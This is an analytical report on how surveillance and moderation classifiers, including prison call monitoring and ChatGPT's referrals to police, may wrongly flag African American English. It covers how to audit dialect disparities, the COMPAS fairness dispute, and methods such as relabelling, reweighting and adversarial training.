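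The ministry's plan includes a separate program that predicts violence on prison wings, and officers can use its predictions to decide whether to move a prisoner. Legal Futures says only that this program analyses "different factors". If those factors included flags from seized phones, a misread message could contribute to a prisoner's transfer without anyone rereading it.

### From a ChatGPT conversation to the police

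Unlike prisoners, ChatGPT users are monitored without first having come to the authorities' attention. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), automated systems search users' conversations for possible violations of the company's rules, using classifiers, reasoning models, lists of blocked terms, and hash matching, which compares files with known harmful ones. Trained reviewers then read the flagged material along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the account or pass the case on for closer investigation.

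The investigators assess the risk using structured criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when a conversation indicates "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases. Users can appeal against a ban, but the post mentions no way to appeal against a referral to the police, and the person referred may not know about it until officers arrive.

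Dialect could bias a classifier, a reasoning model or a reviewer, but not hash matching, which does not interpret language. The post does not describe the classifiers' training data, and nothing in it suggests that OpenAI trained them on arrests, convictions or other justice records. The more relevant evidence is therefore the research on toxicity labels and on language models' associations with AAE, both of which can produce wrongful flags without any crime labels.

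Even that evidence is indirect. The good results of OpenAI's public moderation service on harmless AAE requests are also inconclusive, because they come from image requests, not conversations about violence, and OpenAI has not said that this service produces the flags that lead to referrals.

Violence is also only a small part of what OpenAI reports. According to its *Trust & transparency* page, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, about 300 times as many per quarter as its recent referrals over violence. It is unclear how many of these depended on a classifier's reading of text rather than on a matched image. The page also lists 794 government requests for user data, 28 of them emergencies. The authorities were already interested in those users, so the requests do not measure how often OpenAI's own flags reach the police.

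### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, then killed herself. OpenAI had shut down her ChatGPT account in June 2025 over concerning behaviour but had not told the police, according to CityNews Toronto's *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

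In a letter to the Canadian government 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the account and human reviewers had banned it. The reviewers had also considered referring it but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the referral rule then required.

The classifier had flagged the account, and the miss happened afterwards, in the decision about referral. A lower threshold for automated flags would have sent the reviewers more messages, including more harmless ones, but they had already seen this account. The relevant change was to the referral rule.

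O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had started working with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts several months before the letter, and had made its referral criteria more flexible. OpenAI can now see a possible risk of imminent violence even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Under the new criteria, it would refer the account it banned in June 2025.

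The letter also disclosed that Van Rootselaar had used another ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who return, a direct point of contact with Canadian police, and periodic reviews of the thresholds used by the automated systems. She did not promise to check whether those thresholds produce different error rates for different groups.

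The flexible criteria would have caught this case, but they also leave more to interpretation. Two reviewers will usually agree on whether a message names a target, a weapon and a date. When it names none of these, a reviewer's judgment of whether the writer is dangerous depends more on how they read the tone. A reviewer who does not speak AAE could read too much anger into certain words, as some annotators seem to have done. The change therefore makes knowledge of a user's dialect more important, although no published evidence shows that it has led to more wrongful referrals of any group.

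Lawsuits and a privacy investigation may reveal more about the original decision. British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to hand over documents in September 2026, and the company is challenging the order in court. OpenAI has also asked a judge to dismiss lawsuits over the shooting and to keep the chat records sealed, according to McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* reports that the request to seal the records failed. The logs could show what information the reviewers had when they decided against a referral. But they cannot show how often the system is wrong about harmless users, because they cover only one missed case.

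### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of the year. It has hundreds of millions of users, so this is roughly one referral per million users, or fewer. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the announcement left out the countries and agencies involved, the number of arrests or charges, the kinds of threat, and any figure for an earlier quarter. Readers cannot tell from the total whether the more flexible rule increased referrals, or how many referrals concerned people who posed no danger.

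OpenAI wrote that referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other was about a 36-year-old Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed the Brazilian authorities. The man spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

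He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI passed on his messages without ChatGPT's replies. If that is accurate, investigators had less context than OpenAI's own reviewers. A message like "yes, do that one" can't be understood without the reply before it, and a violent sentence may be an answer to a question about a story. The missing replies could also make a conversation look worse. The case shows how serious the consequences of a flag can be, but it is not evidence of a wrongful referral, since the accusation may be true.

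The same announcement introduced a penalty that may involve no reviewer. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone appears to be fixating on violence or on seriously harming another person, and that OpenAI may temporarily pause the account if this happens several times. Losing a chat is a minor harm compared with a visit from the police, but errors at this stage would affect users directly, and errors caused by dialect would tend to affect the same people repeatedly.

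OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that it will explain how the company trains its systems to detect violence and other problems, which might show what data the classifiers were trained on. OpenAI has not committed to including referral counts by country or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends automatically.

### The case for referring more readily

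Tumbler Ridge is a strong argument for accepting some wrongful referrals. If a correct referral does *b* units of good on average and a wrongful one does *w* units of harm, referring somebody who is dangerous with probability *p* is worthwhile when

p × b > (1 − p) × w, or equivalently p > w / (w + b).

If a correct referral does 99 times as much good as a wrongful one does harm, the cut-off is a 1% probability that the referral is correct. The policy could then be right even though most referrals near the cut-off would concern harmless people. A ratio of this size is not absurd, because eight deaths are far worse than an unnecessary police visit.

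The ratio is hard to estimate for two reasons. A correct referral helps only if the police can prevent the attack, and it is unclear whether a report in June 2025 would have stopped a shooting eight months later. The harm of a wrongful referral ranges from an awkward conversation at the door to weeks in custody, and it may be greater for people from groups the police already treat more harshly.

The argument also assumes that the estimate of *p* is equally reliable for everyone. Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer or a model doubles the odds of danger whenever a user writes in AAE. A user whose true risk is 0.5% would appear to have a risk of about 1% and reach the cut-off, while a user with the same risk who writes in Standard American English would not. The extra referrals would all involve AAE speakers, including those well below the risk level the policy was meant to catch. Correcting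 the estimate would prevent these referrals without raising the cut-off for anyone, so a company that takes the lesson of Tumbler Ridge seriously still needs to test for dialect bias.

Referrals could also bring justice records into classifiers that were not originally trained on them. A company that wants to improve its classifier needs to know which referrals were correct, and an arrest is an obvious sign of a correct referral. If OpenAI used arrests to label referrals, the labels would depend partly on how police in different places respond to a tip, and the classifier would learn from those decisions as well as from what users wrote. OpenAI has not said that it does this, but its two published examples rely on police action to show that referrals work.

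## How to measure a dialect disparity

Securus, the Ministry of Justice and OpenAI have published no error rates by dialect, but each could measure them on texts it already holds. Such an audit tests a finished classifier at a fixed threshold. It measures the combined effect of the labels, training and threshold, but not what investigators do with the flags.

### Collecting innocent texts and counting flags

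The texts should come from the setting where the classifier runs, because a classifier of prison calls may behave differently on tweets. They must also be innocent, and someone who knows the dialect should judge that by reading them, not by looking up a record. The choice of reader matters. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English (AAE) as toxic.

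When real threats are rare, researchers can estimate the false positive rate (FPR) without reading every message. If one message in 1,000 is a threat, a sample of 2,300 contains two or three, so counting all unflagged messages as innocent barely changes the FPR. Readers can concentrate on the flagged messages, with some unflagged ones mixed in so that they can't tell which ones were flagged.

The auditor then counts flags at the threshold the operator uses. Average scores are a poor substitute because they don't show how many messages exceed that threshold. If innocent messages average 0.15 in AAE and 0.10 in Standard American English (SAE), a threshold of 0.9 might flag none of them, or it might flag a few AAE messages that hardly affect the average.

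Message length can complicate the comparison. When Blodgett and O'Connor tested language identifiers, they sorted tweets into four bands by length and drew 2,500 from each group in each band, because short tweets are harder to identify and the groups' tweets differed in length. A gap that remains after this matching has some other cause. But if a classifier makes more mistakes on short messages and one group writes shorter ones, that group's innocent members still get more wrongful flags. An audit should therefore also report the unmatched false positive rates.

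### How many texts an audit needs

Two numbers determine how demanding the audit is. The significance level is the chance of announcing a gap when there is none, usually 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a gap that does exist, and 80% is a common target. For true FPRs of *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of innocent texts needed in each dialect is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

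where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to the 5% level and 80% power. To tell 1% from 2%,

n = 7.84 × (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001 ≈ 2,300.

Smaller gaps take many more texts to detect. Distinguishing a rate of 1% from one of 1.5% takes about 7,700 texts per dialect, while distinguishing 10% from 20% takes about 200.

With 2,300 texts per dialect, an auditor might count 23 wrongful flags in SAE and 46 in AAE. The gap is 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7 points. With 500 texts per dialect and the same rates, the interval would run from −0.5 to 2.5 points. An audit that small would miss a doubling of the FPR about three times out of four, so a finding of "no significant difference" would mean little without the interval.

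The formula assumes that the texts are independent, which is false when one person wrote many of them. De Timmerman and colleagues acknowledge this problem with their interview excerpts, some of which come from the same speakers. If each person contributes *m* texts and the errors on any two of them have a correlation of *r*, the sample has to be 1 + (m − 1)r times as large. With ten messages per person and a correlation of 0.1, a required sample of 2,300 would rise to about 4,400. Collecting a few messages from each of many people is usually better.

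Random sampling may also produce too little AAE. If 5% of messages are in AAE, an auditor would need to sample 46,000 messages to find 2,300 in AAE. In practice, the auditor has to search for AAE, and the search method affects the result.

### Deciding which texts are in AAE

Most of the studies of tweets use the dialect model from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). The model uses census areas of roughly 600 to 3,000 people and learns a separate set of word probabilities for each of four census categories (Black, white, Hispanic and Asian). It treats each tweet as a mixture of the four, starting from the make-up of the writer's neighbourhood and adjusting for the words in the tweet. A tweet from a mostly Black area can therefore get a low AAE probability if its wording is typical of other places.

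The researchers built their AAE collection from the tweets of users for whom the model's estimate was at least 80%. They then checked that these tweets resembled AAE. Of 31 spellings that reflect AAE pronunciation, 30 were more typical of the Black category than of the others, and three AAE constructions, including habitual *be*, were 9 to 14 times as common in this collection as in the white-aligned tweets.

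Raising the cut-off does not necessarily give a purer sample. The three constructions were most common in tweets with probabilities between 70% and 80%, and less common above that, possibly because the highest-scoring tweets are short. The model also considers words one at a time, so it finds little evidence of dialect in "he nice", because both words are ordinary. Its vocabulary dates from 2013. Blodgett and O'Connor hesitate to call the two collections "AAE" and "SAE" because, strictly speaking, the model measures how closely words are associated with neighbourhood demographics.

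A second approach is to ask people their race, or to find where they have stated it. Wood-Doughty, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Using Noisy Self-Reports to Predict Twitter User Demographics*, searched Twitter profiles for statements of race and ethnicity. These statements are noisy, and people who mention their race in a profile may not write like those who don't. The larger problem is that race is an imperfect proxy for dialect. Suppose a classifier has an FPR of 3% on AAE and 1% on everything else, and 40% of Black writers' messages are in AAE. Black writers' overall FPR would be 1.8%, and an auditor who compared races would find less than half of the dialect gap. A court or regulator may care more about race than dialect, though, in which case self-reports are the right basis for the audit.

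The third approach is to have a linguist count dialect features. This is the best evidence that a particular text is in AAE, but it misses many texts from AAE speakers. A linguist who looked for five grammatical features in De Timmerman and colleagues' 100 interview excerpts found none in 37, even though every excerpt came from a conversation with an AAE speaker. An auditor who required at least one feature would discard those 37, and the remaining excerpts would contain more dialect features than AAE speakers' ordinary speech.

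Counting by hand is slow, so auditors may prefer software. With the researchers' standard instructions, GPT-4.1 mini found 92% of the features, but only 51% of its findings were right. High accuracy can also be misleading. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (Dunlap and McCoy, 2026) reports 99% accuracy for a program that detects habitual *be*. But the program found the construction in only about 30 of every 10,000 interview sentences, and a program that never reported such a rare feature could be just as accurate.

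Researchers can combine several features into a dialect density score, as Dorn and colleagues did for their Los Angeles tweets. The score correlated at 0.68 with the share of Black residents in the writer's neighbourhood, which supports its use. However, two of its features are the n-word and "ass", so selecting for high scores also selects for words that many classifiers penalise.

Errors in sorting the texts by dialect usually hide part of a disparity. If the true FPRs are 3% for AAE and 1% for SAE, but a fifth of the "AAE" sample is really SAE and a twentieth of the "SAE" sample is really AAE, the audit will report 2.6% and 1.1%. The audit overstates the disparity if the sorting method and the classifier react to the same words. An auditor who gets similar results from a dialect model and from a smaller sample sorted by a linguist can be more confident in both.

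### Natural texts and paired texts

An audit of natural texts measures how often a classifier wrongly flags speakers in practice, but it can't separate the effect of dialect from the effect of content. A paired test can separate them by using matched guises, as the mock trials did. However, it doesn't measure how often real speakers are wrongly flagged, because half of its messages were never sent.

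An audit of natural texts and a paired test can disagree without either being wrong. For example, a classifier might flag every message containing "opps", a slang word for rivals. If mostly AAE speakers use the word, the audit will find a disparity, but a paired test that keeps "opps" in both versions will not.

The statistics also differ. In a paired test, messages that the classifier flags in both versions or in neither reveal nothing about dialect. McNemar's test, which Kim and colleagues used in their audit of image filters, compares only the pairs with different results. Suppose that out of 2,300 pairs, a classifier flags both versions of 16, only the AAE version of 30, and only the SAE version of 7. The FPRs are 2% and 1%, and the test statistic is

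(30 − 7)² / (30 + 7) = 14.3,

far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. Because each message serves as its own comparison, about 1,260 pairs with this pattern would be enough for 80% power.

Paired tests also make it easy to add dialects. In Kim and colleagues' audit, the image filter NSFW-T was about twice as likely to flag harmless requests in AAE as in SAE. Compared with SAE, it was nearly three times as likely to flag them in Chicano English, about half as likely in Jamaican English, and equally likely in Indian English. An auditor who had compared only Indian English with SAE would have concluded that the filter treats dialects equally.

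### Why a poor rewrite invalidates a pair

In a paired test, the two versions must differ only in dialect. If a rewrite adds a threat, removes a slur or changes the meaning, different scores may be correct, and the pair is no longer evidence about dialect.

The pairs in the mock trials come from *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation* (Groenwold, Ou and colleagues, 2020). Crowdworkers translated real AAE tweets into SAE. The researchers selected the workers by their approval record and location, not by their knowledge of AAE, and told them to translate the n-word but leave other swear words in place. They later had people who know AAE check 156 pairs. Native speakers judged 90% equivalent in meaning, and people who switch between the dialects judged 95% equivalent.

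Because wrongful flags are rare, even a small share of faulty translated pairs can distort the measured gap. If 10% of 2,300 pairs are faulty, that is 230 pairs, while a gap of 1 percentage point amounts to only 23. The faulty pairs could therefore produce the whole gap if the translation removed an alarming word from one in ten of them.

Rewriting in the other direction, from SAE into AAE, causes different problems. *VALUE* (Ziems, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses rules to insert 11 AAE features into SAE text, and fluent speakers checked each type of change. With rules, the auditor knows exactly what changed, but the resulting text captures only part of the dialect. De Timmerman and colleagues cite an experiment on reasoning tasks in which rule-based AAE lowered models' performance considerably less than AAE written by people, so a classifier that passes a rule-based test may still penalise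 real AAE.

Language models can write AAE more fluently, but not necessarily more accurately. When Dunlap and McCoy asked models for tweets in AAE, Llama used habitual *be* in about 4 of every 10,000 sentences, compared with 44 in real tweets. In invented interviews, the models often added poverty, gangs and drug dealers. Such additions would invalidate a test of a threat classifier, because the content would raise the AAE texts' scores. The risk is smaller when a model rewrites an existing message, because it invents less.

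Asking speakers whether a rewrite seems realistic is not enough, because a realistic rewrite can still change the meaning or exaggerate the dialect. In *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (2025), native speakers gave machine rewrites an average of about 8 out of 10 for realism, but those ratings don't measure whether the meaning was preserved. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (2025), Black Americans on average disagreed that the endings of real tweets contained AAE features but agreed that GPT's versions did. The real endings may have been too short to contain many.

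Back-translation is an easy way to check whether a dialect request keeps the original's meaning. Kim and colleagues used a second language model to translate each dialect request back into SAE and found almost no change in toxicity or content. This method catches lost or added meaning but not caricature, because a request full of "da" and "lil'" still translates back into good SAE.

*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* uses back-translation to control for translation errors. It translates real AAE tweets into SAE and then back into AAE, and keeps only tweets for which a model gives both AAE versions the same label. Depending on the model, 13% to 48% of these tweets received a different sentiment label in SAE. Faulty translation therefore explains only a small part of the disagreement. Some of the rest may come from instability, since a model whose labels change easily could give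 both AAE versions the same label by chance. The measure also does not record the direction of each change, which an audit of wrongful flags needs.

The safest procedure is to start with real AAE messages, have people who know both dialects translate them, and have other speakers reject any pair that differs in meaning, tone or threatening content. This review should happen before anyone runs the classifier, because an auditor who has already seen the results might scrutinise only the pairs with inconvenient ones.

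### How biased labels hide a disparity

The measurement is unreliable if the auditor decides which texts are innocent using the same records that trained the classifier. Suppose a test set contains 10,000 innocent AAE texts, and the records wrongly label 200 of them guilty. The classifier has learned from similar mistakes, so it flags 150 of those 200, along with 150 of the other 9,800. Its true false positive rate on these texts is 3%, but the auditor would exclude the 200 mislabeled texts and measure about 1.5%.

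| | True position | Audit that trusts the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent texts | 10,000 | 9,800 |
| Wrongful flags | 300 | 150 |
| False positive rate | 3% | 1.5% |

The audit counts 150 wrongful flags as correct, which halves the measured false positive rate (FPR) for African American English (AAE) texts. If the labels for Standard American English (SAE) texts are correct and their FPR is 1.5%, the auditor will report that the classifier treats the dialects equally, even though it flags innocent AAE texts at twice the rate of innocent SAE texts.

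Label errors distort precision even more. If the test set also contains 100 truly harmful AAE texts and the classifier catches 80 of them, only 80 of its 380 flags are correct, or 21%. The audit would count 230 flags as correct and report 61% precision. A larger test set would not help, because the error is in the labels.

Rereading can reveal the problem if guilt is visible in the text, as it is when the label is "threat". Readers need to check flagged texts recorded as guilty as well as those recorded as harmless, because checking only the latter would confirm the wrong figure in this example. When the label is a conviction for something that happened outside the text, rereading cannot establish who was guilty, and a sensitivity analysis can only show the range of FPRs consistent with the records.

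### The COMPAS dispute

Even with perfect labels, people can disagree about which error rates should be equal. The best-known dispute concerns the risk tool COMPAS. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with later arrests in Broward County. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS rated Black people high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Among those with a new arrest, it rated Black people low risk about half as often as white people. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased.

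Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that precision was about equal across races, meaning that people rated high risk went on to be arrested at about the same rate whether they were Black or white. Other critics of ProPublica showed that the scores were also calibrated.

Both sides had their numbers right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with an identity that holds for any classifier:

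FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − FNR),

where *p* is the base rate and FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of harmful cases that the classifier misses. It follows from counting. The correct flags are the harmful cases that the classifier catches, precision determines how many wrongful flags accompany them, and dividing those by the number of innocent cases gives the FPR.

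Take two groups that each send 1,000 messages. In both, the classifier has a precision of 50% and misses 20% of harmful messages.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 100 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 80 | 40 |
| Wrongful flags | 80 | 40 |
| Innocent messages | 900 | 950 |
| False positive rate | 8.9% | 4.2% |

The classifier catches the same share of harmful messages in both groups, and its flags are equally likely to be correct, yet the false positive rate is more than twice as high in the first group. When base rates differ, no imperfect classifier that catches any harmful messages can have the same precision, false positive rate and false negative rate in both groups.

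In the Broward County data, the recorded base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If precision and FNR were equal across the two groups, these base rates would make the FPR for Black defendants about 1.6 times the FPR for white defendants. The actual gap was wider because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who were arrested again. Chouldechova estimates that lowering the FPR for Black defendants to the white level while keeping precision equal would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who were arrested again.

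Those who want equal FPRs focus on people who are wrongly accused. They argue that equally reliable flags for both races don't help an innocent defendant if the tool is twice as likely to flag innocent people of their race. Chouldechova shows how a gap in FPRs can lead to unequal punishment. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a sentence, the average extra time for people who would not have reoffended is that amount multiplied by their group's FPR. With a penalty of 12 months and FPRs 20 percentage points apart, they would serve an average of 2.4 months more in one group than in the other.

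Those who prefer equal precision or calibration argue that a judge needs "high risk" to mean the same thing for every defendant. Otherwise, the judge would have reason to discount the score for one race, and defendants with the same chance of reoffending would get different ratings. Calibration is also an established standard in educational and psychological testing. Because the FPR depends on the base rate, a gap in FPRs does not by itself prove that a tool misjudges anyone.

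The relevant measure of disparate false accusation is the false positive rate (FPR), because it is the share of innocent messages that are wrongly flagged. The audit should still include precision, which an investigator needs to judge how much weight a flag deserves. The objection about base rates is serious for audits of natural texts, where one group may really send more threats. It does not apply to a sound paired test, because both versions of each message have the same content, so the base rates are equal and cannot explain a gap.

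### When the base rates come from biased records

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute measured reoffending by arrests, which Chouldechova calls a key limitation. If police catch offenders at different rates in different groups, the *p* in the identity partly measures policing.

Suppose the base rate of 5% in the table is wrong, and the second group sent 100 harmful messages, 50 of which nobody recorded. The true base rate is 10% in both groups. The second group's true FPR depends on how many of the unrecorded messages the classifier flagged. If it flagged none, all 40 flags counted as wrongful were wrongful, and the FPR is 40 out of 900, or 4.4%. If it flagged 40, those flags were all correct, and the FPR is zero. The first group's FPR is 8.9% in either case, so the gap remains, but a difference in base rates no longer explains it.

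Fogliato and colleagues found much the same when they assumed equal reoffending in the COMPAS data, where most of the gaps grew.

Equal precision also becomes harder to interpret. If police watch one group more closely, a flag on one of its members is more likely to be followed by an arrest, which exaggerates how reliable that group's flags are compared with the other group's. A tool with equal precision for arrests could therefore have unequal precision for offences.

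For robbery and assault, by contrast, police were less likely to arrest Black offenders, so the true base rates might differ by more than the records show. More of the gap in FPRs would then be compatible with equal precision. An auditor who uses base rates to excuse a disparity therefore needs an estimate that does not come from arrests, such as a victim survey for offences or, for threats, a random sample of messages that speakers of each dialect have read.

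## How to reduce wrongful flags

If an audit shows that a classifier wrongly flags text in one dialect more often than in another, closing the gap means changing the labels, the choice of examples, the training procedure, the threshold, or what people do with a flag. Researchers have tested changes to training mostly on toxic-language classifiers, and changes to decisions mostly on risk scores. There appears to be no published test of any of these remedies on a text classifier trained on justice records.

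### Labels that describe the message

A developer who wants to find threats can define a threat and have people check each message against the definition, instead of labelling everything a convicted person wrote as criminal. The definition might be "states an intention to hurt somebody, and is not a joke, a quotation or a lyric". Annotators need to know African American English (AAE) to apply the definition to messages written in it, since crowdworkers judged the same AAE tweets less harshly once they knew which dialect the tweets were in.

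Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021) tested whether correcting labels also corrects the classifier in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*. They had GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, rewrite AAE tweets from the Founta dataset in white-aligned English. If annotators had called a tweet toxic but a classifier rated the rewritten version harmless, the researchers relabeled the tweet as harmless. This changed 954 of the 8,260 toxic labels on AAE tweets.

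A classifier trained on the corrected labels had a false positive rate of 12.7% on AAE tweets, down from 16.8%. Its F1 fell from 92.3% to 91.6%, but the test set still had the old labels, so some of that drop may come from correct predictions being scored as errors.

The corrections were rough. Zhou and colleagues read 50 of the changed tweets and agreed with 84% of the changes. In one tweet, GPT-3 had replaced the n-word with "guy", which changes more than the dialect. The classifier that judged the rewritten tweets was also trained on the original labels or on labels copied from them. They warn against using the method in practice and recommend recruiting AAE speakers or experts. A developer with a small budget could have these reviewers start with the AAE messages labelled harmful, since any wrongful flags would be among them.

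If the label records whether someone committed a crime, such as a robbery, rereading the text cannot confirm it, and the developer can only look for a better proxy. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) argues that drug arrests are so racially skewed that nobody should use them to predict reoffending. Arrests for violence are closer to what courts want to know, but they are rarer, so the classifier has fewer examples to learn from.

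Training a classifier on another program's output is risky because the classifier can widen the disparities in that output. COMPAS rated Black people as high risk 2.1 times as often as others. When Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a simple model on those ratings, the ratio in its predictions was 2.7.

### Matching and reweighting the examples

Correct labels are not enough to prevent wrongful flags if most of the threats in the training data are in African American English and most of the harmless messages are not. The best remedy is to collect harmless messages from the same places and kinds of people as the threats. If that is impossible, the developer can reweight the examples, making some count more than others during training. A standard weight for each combination of dialect and label is the number of examples expected if the two were unrelated, divided by the actual number.

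| | Actual number | Expected number | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAE threats | 600 | 150 | 0.25 |
| AAE harmless | 900 | 1,350 | 1.50 |
| SAE threats | 400 | 850 | 2.13 |
| SAE harmless | 8,100 | 7,650 | 0.94 |

Before reweighting, AAE makes up 60% of the threats and 10% of the harmless messages. Afterwards it makes up 15% of each, so dialect alone no longer helps predict the label.

Reweighting doesn't add new examples. If the data contain only 20 harmless AAE messages, giving them a large weight makes the classifier fit those 20 more closely, but it learns nothing about other harmless messages AAE speakers write. Reweighting also doesn't correct wrong labels. And if one group really does send more threats, weighting the data so that threat rates match across groups removes that real difference along with the spurious one, which may make the classifier somewhat less accurate.

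Zhou and colleagues used the Founta dataset to test several methods for automatically removing misleading examples. One, called AFLite, discards examples that very simple classifiers get right, on the theory that a spurious clue makes them easy. Another keeps only the third of the examples that are hardest for a model to classify. A different approach keeps all the data but trains the classifier alongside a small companion model that receives only the dialect as input. The classifier then gains less from learning what the companion already predicts. The developer discards the companion after training.

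The last column of the table shows the share of Black writers' tweets that the classifier flagged, divided by the same share for white writers. The data are 12,000 tweets by people who had reported their race.

| Method | FPR on AAE tweets | Black-to-white ratio of flags |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 16.8% | 1.74 |
| Companion model | 16.1% | 1.67 |
| AFLite | 16.8% | 1.59 |
| Hardest third | 13.7% | 1.84 |
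| Random third | 16.7% | 1.60 |
| Corrected labels | 12.7% | 1.53 |

AFLite did no better than randomly discarding two-thirds of the data. Keeping only the hardest third reduced dialect bias but slightly widened the racial gap, so a developer who checked only one of these measures would have misjudged the method. Correcting the labels did best on both measures, even though a program made the corrections. As in Sap and colleagues' study, the racial comparison assumes that the two groups' tweets are equally toxic.

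The classifier trained on the hardest third was also slightly more accurate overall than the one trained on everything (94.5% vs. 94.2%). Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite research arguing that this is common, and that a prediction problem almost always has several equally accurate models, some of which treat groups more equally than others. It therefore makes sense to train several versions and compare their false positive rates by dialect before choosing one.

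### Hiding the dialect during training

Adversarial training is meant to stop a classifier from using dialect. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Xia, Field and Tsvetkov, 2020) describes a version in which an encoder turns each tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier uses these numbers to predict whether the tweet is toxic, and a second network, the adversary, uses them to predict whether the tweet is in African American English (AAE).

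The encoder and classifier first train together in the ordinary way. Then two steps alternate. In one, the adversary practises recognising AAE from the encoder's numbers. In the other, the encoder and classifier change so as to minimise

α × L(C(H(x)), y) + (1 − α) × L(D(H(x)), 0.5).

Here *x* is the tweet, *y* its toxicity label, H the encoder, C the classifier, D the adversary and L the loss, which grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The first term shrinks as toxicity predictions become more accurate. The second is smallest when the adversary gives AAE a probability of exactly 0.5, meaning that it can only guess. The usual loss is 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and 1.20 at 0.9, so training pushes the encoder to remove whatever made the adversary confident. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.05, which puts 95% of the weight on confusing the adversary.

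The method was tested on African American English (AAE) tweets from two toxicity datasets, Founta and Davidson, and on 20,000 other AAE tweets that were assumed to be harmless. The false positive rates are for the label "abusive" in Founta and "offensive" in Davidson.

| Training data | Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | FPR, AAE tweets in the dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
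| | FPR, other AAE tweets | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| | Accuracy, all tweets in the dataset | 81.2% | 80.3% |
| Davidson | FPR, AAE tweets in the dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| | FPR, other AAE tweets | 23.7% | 24.3% |
| | Accuracy, all tweets in the dataset | 91.9% | 90.7% |

On the Founta dataset, the method removed two or three wrongful flags per 100 harmless AAE tweets and lowered accuracy by about one point. On the Davidson dataset, the false positive rate for AAE tweets rose from 38.3% to 42.6%. That is a difference of only about two tweets, because annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test set toxic, which left 49 harmless ones. However, the larger collection also shows no improvement. Xia and colleagues report false positive rates only for AAE tweets, so it is unclear how much the gap between AAE and other tweets narrowed on the Founta dataset.

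The encoder never hid the dialect completely. The adversary's accuracy fell by 2 to 10 percentage points during training, and when the researchers trained for longer, the toxicity classifier's accuracy collapsed. In these datasets, African American English and text labeled toxic share too much vocabulary for the encoder to remove the dialect signal and keep the toxicity signal.

Even perfect hiding would not repair wrong labels. Suppose that friends often send each other a certain kind of joking insult, and that annotators wrongly label 30% of the AAE versions and 2% of the SAE versions as threats. A classifier that can see the dialect will learn scores of about 0.30 and 0.02. One that cannot see it has to give both versions the same score, which will be the average. If 80% of these jokes are in AAE, the average is

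0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2% = 24.4%.

The AAE score falls only from 0.30 to 0.24, and the SAE score rises to 0.24, although all the messages are harmless. At a threshold of 0.2, the classifier would flag them all, and four in five flags would fall on AAE speakers. A paired test would find no dialect gap, because both versions get the same score. Hiding the dialect can still be worthwhile, since it stops the classifier from treating grammar as evidence. But the labeling error now makes the classifier treat the joke as evidence instead, and only relabeling the jokes can correct that.

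### Teaching the dialect instead

A classifier arguably needs more information about dialect, because it cannot interpret habitual *be* without recognising it. In *Disentangling Dialect from Social Bias via Multitask Learning to Improve Fairness*, Spliethöver, Menon and Wachsmuth (2024) trained a language model to detect both AAE and offensiveness in posts. The two tasks share an encoder, so the model can use what it learns about AAE grammar when classifying offensiveness. They also trained a version to predict five related labels together, including whether a post was lewd and whether it targeted a social group.

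| Training | FPR, AAE posts | FPR, other posts |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness only | 37.2% | 19.0% |
| Offensiveness and dialect | 35.4% | 19.3% |
| Five related labels | 33.1% | 18.1% |
| Five related labels and dialect | 35.3% | 18.9% |

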